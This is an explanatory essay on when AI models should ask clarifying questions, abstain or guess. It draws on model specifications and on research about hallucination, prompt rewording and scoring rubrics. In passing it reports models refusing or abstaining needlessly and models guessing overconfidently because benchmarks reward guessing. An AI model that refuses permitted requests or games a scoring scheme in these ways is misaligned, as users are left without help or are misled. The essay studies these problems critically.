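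OpenAI's update to the document on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The version of 29 October 2026 reorganized the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Under that version, a model should cover all the readings of an ambiguous question where possible and seek clarification as needed, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

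The new version also gives more guidance on using what a model remembers instead of asking. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model comparing job offers, which may use a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later orders a chocolate fondant, the model should ask one question and respect the answer, but it should not ask anything if the order is for cupcakes for their child's class.

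thezvi's main criticism is that many of the new examples have more than one sufficient reason for the right answer, so they teach little about hard decisions. In one of them, a user orders chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. Before placing the order, the model should ask whether to add an allergy note. Almost any way of weighing the delay against the risk gives that result, because the question takes seconds and the mistake could be fatal. An example with a mild preference and a small downside would be more instructive.

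Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules and decision procedures, and aims to give Claude enough understanding to work out suitable rules for itself. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, thezvi notes that its honesty properties include being calibrated. Calibration determines how confident an answer should sound, but not whether the model should ask a question instead. A model that correctly assigns 60% and 40% to two readings of a question still has to weigh the drawbacks of asking against those of answering the wrong reading.

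OpenAI's approach makes it easier for an outsider to check a particular response, since the Rochester and Giants examples label some replies as violations. Anthropic's leaves more room for cases that no example covers. The two may differ less in practice than in wording, because context can override OpenAI's guideline on clarifying questions. Neither document is evidence of what models do, and OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its models did not yet fully follow the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

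### Why rating single replies discourages questions

How developers collect preferences may explain part of the gap between these aims and actual behaviour. As with InstructGPT, raters usually see a conversation and rank several candidates for the next reply. A clarifying question looks like a delay next to a direct answer that seems complete, because the question's benefit appears only after the user has replied.

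Suppose ten raters see a question about "football", which six take to mean American football and four take to mean soccer. One reply answers for American football, and the other asks which sport the user means. The six will probably prefer the direct answer because it gives them what they wanted, so a majority vote favours it. If the raters could continue the conversation, the clarifying question would lead to the right answer for all ten instead of only six.

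Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) offered this explanation as speculation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. As a remedy, they proposed scoring a reply by the answer the user eventually gets.

### Rewarding the eventual answer

Zhang and colleagues used real Google searches for which several people had supplied answers. Where the answers differed, the researchers treated each one as the answer that a different user wanted. Their method had four steps:

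1. GPT-4 wrote clarifying questions that would separate the possible answers, and small models learned to imitate them.
2. Each model produced six candidate questions for a search.
3. A second model played each user in turn and replied to every candidate question. A third model then used the reply to give a final answer.
4. The researchers scored each candidate question by the share of users who got the answer they wanted. They then trained the model to make the better candidate in each pair more probable and the worse one less probable.

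The score for a question q is

score(q) = (number of users who get the expected answer) ÷ k

where k is the number of users. For a direct answer, the score is the share of users whose expected answer it matches. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, which discourages unnecessary questions.

The test set contained 1,960 searches, of which 1,172 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each. The table gives F1 scores, which penalize both missed and wrong answers. The single-reply baseline ranked the same candidate questions with a reward model trained on 3.8 million ratings of single replies.

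| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-reply reward | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, later-turn reward | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers, later-turn reward | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The later-turn reward beat the single-reply reward by 4 to 6 points on every model. The single-reply reward helped Llama 2 but made almost no difference to the other two. Ratings of single replies are therefore a poor guide to which clarifying questions are useful. It is plausible that single-reply ratings also make a model ask less often, but these comparisons did not test that, because both candidates in each one were questions.

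Asking also helped on unambiguous searches, where Llama 2 scored 38.3 when it always asked and 25.4 when it answered directly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recover correct answers in general. But the simulated user had access to the answer, which may account for some of this gain. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still include hints that a real user could not give.

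Deciding when to ask was much harder than asking. Models that could choose between asking a question and answering directly (last row of the table) lost most of the benefit. The Llama 2 version asked about 56% of the time. Its choices matched human judgements of which searches were ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It did better at answering directly when a search was unambiguous and its answer was right (61.9% against 55.4%). A separate model trained only to decide whether to ask agreed with the human labels more often (59.0%) but led to slightly worse final answers. Zhang and colleagues think their own model was better at avoiding questions whose replies it could not use, which corresponds to a low value of a in the calculation.

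The models could only ask one question or give one answer. They could not list answers for several interpretations, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is sometimes more appropriate. The searches in their test have answers only a few words long, so reading two or three answers would probably be less work for the user than replying to a question. The method may therefore be more valuable for long tasks than for short ones like these.

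Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to longer tasks in *CollabLLM*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on writing documents, programming and mathematics, with a simulated user who did not reveal their whole goal at the start. They scored each reply by simulating several continuations of the conversation and averaging the rewards. Each conversation's reward was its task success plus a language model's rating of how well the assistant interacted, minus a penalty for length. A question therefore scored well only if it improved the later turns enough to outweigh the length it added.

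The trained model outperformed the baselines by an average of 18.5% on the tasks and 46.3% on interactivity, as judged by language models. In a test with 201 people, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Results from real people are more informative than those from a simulated user, and these suggest that asking questions can save time overall on a long task. But the training rewarded several aspects of collaboration at once, so the improvement is not due to clarifying questions alone.

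### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Stating an assumption limits the harm of a wrong guess only if the model can change course when the user corrects it. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related ability in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, mathematics and summarization, into pieces. A simulated user first gave the general aim, then revealed at most one further detail per turn. By the end, the model had all the information in the original instruction.

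Across more than 200,000 conversations, 15 models performed 39% worse on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Information lost by splitting the instruction cannot explain most of the drop, because the models kept about 95% of their performance when they received all the pieces in a single message.

Laban and colleagues ran each task several times to measure both a model's best results and its consistency. When the details of a task were spread over several messages, the best results fell by only about 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models often filled in missing details with assumptions, attempted a full solution too early, and then kept relying on that attempt after the user had supplied information that should have changed it. Repeating every detail in a final message recovered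 only part of the loss.

Whether guessing is better than asking depends partly on how often the user's correction works. In the hypothetical case with two readings and short answers, the user lost an average of 14 seconds when the model stated an assumption, but that figure assumes the correction always worked. If a failed correction takes the user another five minutes, asking first is better once more than 13% of corrections fail. The experiment did not measure that failure rate, because its later messages mostly added details and did not explicitly reject a reading. A correction such as "No, I meant the American state" is clearer.

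The simulated user also revealed the next detail whether or not the model asked for it, so the study measures how well models recover from an incomplete start, not how much a good question would have helped.

The best models in the study, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, so the 39% figure should not be applied to current ones. HalluHard, a more recent study, indicates that the problem has not disappeared, since newer models also later repeated some of the incorrect references they had given in the first turn. But neither study settles whether the newest models recover from a wrong assumption about the user's meaning.

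### The cost of asking too often

Most prompts do not need a clarifying question, so unnecessary questions add up quickly. In a hypothetical set of 100 prompts, ten have two readings and the penalties from the first column of the earlier table. For simplicity, the model can only guess silently or ask.

| Policy | Questions asked | Total time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 20 minutes |
| Always ask | 100 | 50 minutes |
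| Ask about exactly the ten ambiguous prompts | 10 | 5 minutes |
| Ask about 80% of ambiguous prompts and 20% of clear ones | 26 | 17 minutes |

Always asking wastes more time than never asking. Even a model that detects 80% of the ambiguous prompts saves only about three minutes over one that never asks, because 18 of its 26 questions are unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues' selective model would do worse, since its choices about when to ask barely matched human judgements of ambiguity.

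Frequent requests to confirm trivial actions could also train people to approve everything automatically, OpenAI warns in its 2025 document. A question before an irreversible payment would then offer little protection, because the user would click "yes" without reading it. Interruptions are especially disruptive when a model works alone on a long task. If it stops overnight to ask which font to use, the user may lose hours.

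A model that asks a question can reduce the delay by working while it waits for the answer. For a business trip, it might ask about the budget and look up flights and hotels in the meantime, but book nothing until the user replies. According to Releasebot, OpenAI introduced a related feature in March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which can show its plan at the start so that the user can redirect it partway through. This lets the user see some of the model's assumptions without having to answer a question about each one.

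Needless refusals frustrate users too. In its release notes for GPT-5.3 Instant, also from March 2026, OpenAI says the model produces fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats, and attributes the changes to user feedback. The notes give no figures, so they don't show how many people had complained.

When the model could have helped, refusing is worse for the user than asking. A user can answer a question and still get the result, but a user who is told "I can't answer that" has to rephrase the request or look elsewhere. Training can make this problem worse, as Judge-Then-Solve did when it made models decline some complete questions. A fair test of whether a model asks at the right time should therefore include both clear and vague prompts, and count the user's extra turns as well as evaluate the final answers.

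## Prompt wording that helps, and its limits

Rewording a question can fix some wrong answers but not others. If a model gives the wrong date for a treaty but the right one when asked slightly differently, it has learned the date and better wording can help. If it gives a wrong date for every wording, the user probably needs another source.

### Errors that disappear when the question is reworded

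Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, turned this difference into a test. They take a factual question that a model got wrong and put it to the same model in many other ways that add no information. These include up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions (such as "Output only the answer") and five settings for how randomly the model picks its next token. They then give the question one of three labels:

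- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version gets the right answer.
- **Confabulation:** every version gets a wrong answer, and no reply expresses doubt.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version gets the right answer, but at least one gets a reply such as "I don't know".

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", even though they know that Noah built the ark.

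Suppose a model answers "Sydney" to "Australia's capital?" but "Canberra" to "Which city is the capital of Australia?" The wrong answer is a semantic illusion, because the model answers correctly when the question is reworded. Suppose instead that the model gives a different wrong date each time someone rewords a question about an obscure person's birthday. That is a confabulation, because none of the dates is right. If the model answers "I don't know" to one of the rewordings, the label changes to expressed uncertainty.

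Kim and colleagues ran the test on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using trivia and SimpleQA questions with short, definite answers. About ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as 30. The table shows the labels for the questions the models got wrong.

| | Answer-only instructions | The same, plus one inviting "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
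| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

More than 60% of these errors therefore disappeared under at least one wording. But for the median semantic illusion, only 13% of paraphrases got the right answer from Llama and 17% from Gemma, so a user who rewords such a question once will usually get another wrong answer. Trying ten wordings might produce the right answer once or twice, but the user would have no way to tell which answer was right.

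Lucky guesses also inflate the share of semantic illusions, because one right answer is enough for the label. If a model has a 2% chance of guessing correctly each time, it has a 45% chance of getting at least one right answer in 30 independent attempts. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases did not give the answer away, but that cannot rule out lucky guesses.

The labels still help predict which errors are easy to correct. Published methods that rely on signs of a model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4% of the confabulations. Kim and colleagues recommend trying other phrasings before giving a model outside knowledge, since retrieval is unnecessary if rewording alone fixes the error. Of the 91 papers on hallucination they reviewed, about 15% concluded that models needed new knowledge, and most of those had not tested whether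 rewording the prompt would fix the errors.

### Dividing the blame between prompt and model

Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, tried to divide the blame for a whole model's errors. They gave five open models the same tasks with five kinds of prompt: a plain question, a question with worked examples, a clear instruction, a request to think step by step, and a vague or misleading prompt. They then calculated two metrics from the hallucination rates:

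prompt sensitivity = average of |rate with each prompt − the model's mean rate|

model variability = average of |rate of each model − the mean rate for that prompt|

For example, if a model's rates with the five prompts are 40%, 30%, 30%, 25% and 25%, its mean is 30%. The rates differ from the mean by 10, 0, 0, 5 and 5 points, an average of 4 points, so the model's prompt sensitivity is 0.04.

Each score is classified as high or low relative to the median of the five models. Hallucinations are attributed to the prompt when prompt sensitivity is high and model variability is low, and to the model when the pattern is reversed. LLaMA 2 was classified as "prompt-dominant" and DeepSeek 67B as "model-dominant".

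These metrics measure differences between hallucination rates, and those differences are a poor guide to causes. If a set of questions asks about facts that no model has learned, and every model invents an answer to every prompt, all the rates are equal and both metrics are zero. The scheme classifies these errors as noise, although the cause is missing knowledge. A model can also have high variability because it is better than the others. DeepSeek had the highest variability of the five models and the lowest average hallucination rate, at 23.2%.

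Using medians as cut-offs is also a problem because some models will count as high however small the differences are. Anh-Hoang and colleagues do not always follow the rule either, as they call Mistral 7B's errors "mixed-origin" even though it scored below both medians and should have been left unclassified. They also report hallucination rates for GPT-4 but state that they did not evaluate it.

The raw rates may be more useful than the labels. On average, models hallucinated 38.3% of the time with vague prompts and 18.1% with step-by-step prompts, but the gap probably exaggerates the effect of clear wording. One vague prompt also contains a false claim ("the Swiss capital, which I think is Geneva"). The example step-by-step prompt includes the sentence "The capital is Bern", which gives away the answer unless it is meant as part of the model's reply. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers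 write that prompt type had only a weak effect.

### Supplying what is missing

For a vague question, the most useful change is to add the missing detail. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) studied such questions in standard benchmarks. The title question does not specify the championship, the year, or whether "richest" refers to income or to the owner's wealth.

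Researchers used a language model to classify questions from several widely used datasets and found that between 16% and more than 50% were underspecified. Models did significantly worse on these questions. When the researchers rewrote them to be fully specified without changing the expected answers, performance consistently improved.

Sadi and colleagues had done the opposite, removing the subject from clear questions, and selective risk rose. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that missing details cause wrong answers. But Huang and colleagues describe their result as an upper bound. Since the expected answer stayed the same, each rewrite had to match the meaning the benchmark intended. Users can add the meaning they intend, but a model rewriting the question alone has to guess it.

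A long, formal prompt can still lack necessary detail. Anh-Hoang and colleagues score a prompt's clarity with a six-point checklist: a role for the model, an output format, units, a date or version, a policy on sources, and a rule for what to do when unsure. Five points make a prompt "specific". No item requires the prompt to identify its subject, so "Of which tribe was this chief?" could score all six points if those instructions were added.

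In *No One Size Fits All*, Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic rewriting helps when the rewriter is given only the question. GPT-4o rewrote questions in five ways and also answered them. The table shows average accuracy over 16 test sets.

| Treatment of the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No change | 68.1% |
| Paraphrase it | 68.2% |
| Simplify its grammar | 68.2% |
| Resolve vague references | 66.1% |
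| Define technical terms | 65.8% |
| Add detail | 61.9% |
| Let a program choose among the five, ignoring the question's features | 75.6% |
| Let a program choose among the five, using the question's features | 76.6% |

Using the same rewrite for every question either made almost no difference or lowered accuracy. A rewrite that resolves vague references can replace "it" with a name from earlier in the question, but it cannot supply a name the user never gave. Adding detail did worst overall, perhaps because some additions changed the question's meaning, but it helped in some cases. For example, GPT-4o counted eight whole numbers in a range whose lower limit was unclear, then correctly counted nine when the rewritten question included both limits.

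The methods in the last two rows of the table use bandit algorithms, which try different options, receive a score for each and gradually favour those that score well. The input features were 17 properties of each question's wording, similar to those Watson and colleagues linked to risk. For instance, the program learned that adding detail worked well for questions that need specialist knowledge, while simplifying worked poorly for questions with superlatives.

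A program that ignored the features did almost as well, so this is weaker evidence for matching the rewrite to the question than it looks. According to the published scores, picking the best of the five rewrites separately for each test set would average only 68.9%. A program that ignores the question should not beat that by almost 7 points, so something other than this matching may account for most of the improvement.

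The choice of questions also favoured rewriting. Cho and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in their original form but got wrong in one to three of five paraphrases. This ensured that the model could produce every answer and that its errors were semantic illusions. In early tests with the original benchmark wording, the programs mostly learned not to rewrite the questions, probably because GPT-4o had memorized them. The method also needs a score for each answer, which ordinary users do not have, though a company with many past questions and verified answers could use it.

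### Permission to abstain

Models do not reliably follow a short instruction to answer only if certain. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday despite such an instruction.

Kim and colleagues report a much more encouraging result, with confabulations falling from 36% to 4% after they added "If uncertain, say: I don't know", but much of this drop could come from how they assign labels. If a model expresses doubt under any tested condition, its confabulation is relabelled as expressed uncertainty, even if it confidently gives wrong answers under all the others. By this rule, the birthday question would also have changed labels if DeepSeek had abstained on a fourth attempt. The models could therefore express doubt about most of these questions under some wording, but a user who adds the instruction once may not see that doubt.

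The labels also don't show whether the instruction replaces correct answers with "I don't know". If one version of a question gets the right answer and another gets "I don't know", the question is still labeled a semantic illusion. The instruction probably does lose some correct answers, because an earlier study found that offering an "Unknown" option made models abstain on many questions they could otherwise answer.

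Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results for GPT-5-mini give a clearer picture of what such wording changes.

| | Plain question | Told to guess if unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 21.8% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.7% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 1.5% |

The instruction to guess made the model answer another 61.7% of the questions. Right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and wrong ones by about 56, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right if its other answers stayed the same. When given only the question, the model had been right on 43% of its attempts, so its abstentions were mostly sensible.

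Telling a model to look for false premises can also make it object to sound questions. In Wagner's test, Llama 3.1 8B objected to many of them.

### Splitting a task into steps

A user can divide the work among several prompts or ask the model to reason step by step within one reply, and the two methods help in different ways.

Step-by-step reasoning helps when the model has the relevant facts but does not use them. In one of Anh-Hoang and colleagues' examples, Mistral 7B placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin when the prompt was vague and in Paris when it reasoned in steps. But when a model lacked the facts, reasoning sometimes led to a longer and more elaborate wrong answer. This can be worse for the user than a short guess because the explanation makes the answer look well supported.

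The instruction probably helps current reasoning models less, since they already write out intermediate steps. It also does little for a prompt with too many constraints, because planning first made no consistent difference in Vasileva's test.

Dividing the work among several prompts also lets the user check each part and redo only what failed. In the earlier example of seven recipes of exactly 80 words each, a model with a 90% chance of meeting each limit gets all seven right in a single response about 48% of the time. If the user requests the whole set again until all seven are right in one response, the model writes about 15 recipes on average, compared with about eight if the user requests one recipe at a time and repeats only the failures. These figures assume that attempts are independent. In practice, a model may fail repeatedly on the same recipe, in which case the user can change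 that prompt.

Models in Laban and colleagues' test did much worse when the details of one task arrived over several messages. When a user divides a task, each prompt should therefore ask for one complete part of the result and contain every requirement for that part. For example, a prompt for Tuesday's recipe should repeat the nut allergy even if the user mentioned it on Monday. Repetition makes the conversation longer, but it helped in the test where researchers repeated all the earlier instructions at the end.

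### Asking for a short answer

A short answer contains fewer claims that could be false, but it also leaves less room to correct a false premise, state an assumption or express doubt. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that instructions to be concise made several models more likely to hallucinate on its Phare benchmark.

A user can ask for a brief answer and still invite the model to abstain, since "I don't know" is itself short. One such prompt is "Answer in one phrase, or say that you don't know." Of the four instructions Kim and colleagues tested, the only one that invited "I don't know" was also the only one that did not ask for a brief answer, so their test does not show how well models abstain when asked to be brief.

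The same applies to answers in a fixed format. One of Anh-Hoang and colleagues' specific prompts asks for a single city name for a program to read, and tells the model to output "UNKNOWN" if it is unsure. Without that option, the model can follow the format only by naming a city. For answers in ordinary prose, a user can limit the length but exempt corrections, for example by adding "If my question contains a mistake, explain it first, however long that takes."

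### Stating the cost of a wrong answer

An open rubric tells the model how correct answers, errors and abstentions will be scored, and so specifies how sure it needs to be to answer. The instruction "Answer only if you are sure" leaves that threshold unspecified. Kalai and colleagues propose adding open rubrics to existing benchmarks so that models no longer gain by guessing whenever they are unsure.

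Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, and therefore better than abstaining, only if

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

The table applies this to the four penalties the researchers tested. The last column gives the expected score for an answer with an 80% chance of being right.

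| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer when the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 and abstain when it is 9.

A rubric can set the same threshold by rewarding abstention. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns nothing, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their main experiment because they consider it easier to understand. A small test with penalties gave similar results.

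In February 2026 they added these rubrics to all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. The next table shows the models' scores with a penalty of 1, which equal the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. For the last column, each model also answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed.

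| | Rubric not stated | Rubric stated | Rubric stated, with two-answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rubric raised every model's score, so the wording improved the balance between right and wrong answers. But without the two-answer check, all four models scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than the zero they would have scored by abstaining on every question.

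A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right. A model that followed the rubric perfectly would answer only when its chance of being right was above 75%, so more than 75% of its attempts should be right. The four models were therefore overconfident. They answered fewer questions when given the threshold, but still too many. The same reasoning applies to the 90% threshold.

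The two-answer check had lowered accuracy under ordinary scoring, but with an open rubric it raised all four models' scores at every penalty. It helped slightly even with no penalty, because the model then used its two attempts to pick the better answer instead of abstaining.

The experiment covers only short factual questions, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A deployed chatbot also receives no points for its answers. Whether it follows a rubric in a user's prompt depends on how it was trained to handle such instructions.

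Still, stating the stakes can be useful for encouraging guesses as well as discouraging them. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the rubric set no penalty for errors and included an instruction to always guess. The extra guesses would help someone trying to remember a film's title, who can recognize the right one, but not someone checking a medicine dose.

### One prompt, rewritten

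The following hypothetical prompt is vague, asks for facts the model may lack and contains too many requirements:

> Can you do the grant thing for our garden? Keep it short but cover everything, exactly 250 words, friendly but formal, no jargon, with the deadline, a budget and five studies showing that gardens help kids.

The prompt does not identify the grant or the garden. The deadline may have been announced after the model's training ended, and a demand for five studies could lead the model to invent some. "Short" also conflicts with "cover everything".

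A better approach starts with the facts:

> I run a primary school in Leeds, England, with 200 pupils. We want £2,000 for a vegetable garden. The fund's guidance notes are below. Using only the notes, list the deadline, who can apply and the questions on the form. Write "not stated" for anything they leave out. If we don't seem to qualify, explain that first, even if it makes the answer longer.

Once the user has checked the reply against the notes, they can ask for one section of the application:

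> Write our answer to "How will the project benefit children?" in 200 to 250 words of plain English. Use only the facts about our school listed below. Where you need a fact I haven't given, write "to add".

The budget can go in a third prompt. The studies need a separate prompt, with web search, for "up to five" of them, each with a link and the passage that supports the claim.

| Change | Evidence for it |
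|---|---|
| Identify the school, the fund and the amount | Huang and colleagues improved performance by making vague questions fully specified. |
| Paste in the guidance notes | The models in Şenol and colleagues' test answered nearly every question when the document contained the answer. |
| Allow "not stated" and "to add" | Kim and colleagues saw far more expressions of doubt when a prompt invited them. |
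| Let a warning exceed the expected length | Requests for concise answers increased hallucination in Giskard's test. |
| Replace "exactly 250" with a range | GPT-4o often missed an exact number of sentences but rarely missed a required keyword. |
| Remove "short but cover everything" | Models usually respond to conflicting instructions without mentioning the conflict. |
| Request one section at a time | The chance of meeting every constraint falls as constraints accumulate. |
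| Ask for the passage behind each study | With web search, most remaining errors about research papers were real citations that did not support the claim. |

The evidence is stronger for some of these changes than for others. Huang and colleagues directly tested the effect of missing details, but nobody has shown that specifying a word range reduces errors in grant applications, and nobody has tested all the changes together. The rewritten prompts also take longer to write, which is worthwhile for a grant application but not for a birthday message.

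### What wording cannot do

No wording can bring out a fact that the model never learned. Pasting in a document or searching the web can help, but only if the source contains the fact and the model uses it. In Kim and colleagues' tests, only methods that added outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, and that share was still only about 20%.

A user also can't easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or just needs different wording. The paraphrase test works for researchers because they already have the right answer. Someone who gets "Sydney" from one wording and "Canberra" from another learns that at least one answer is wrong, but has to look up which. Even if ten wordings all get the same answer, it could still be a confabulation.

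Asking a model for a confidence score does not reliably reveal wrong answers. When Kim and colleagues asked models for a score from 0% to 100%, the models often gave high scores to wrong answers. Scores were close to zero mainly when the model had already declined to answer, so they added little information to the text of the response.

A perfectly calibrated model can still give false answers. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that gets every question wrong but always reports 0% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated even though it hallucinates every time. A model that is always right but still reports 0% confidence never hallucinates, yet it is very poorly calibrated. Users could ignore the always-wrong model's answers if they read its confidence score and trusted it. With a real model, they would first need to compare its scores with verified answers to similar questions.
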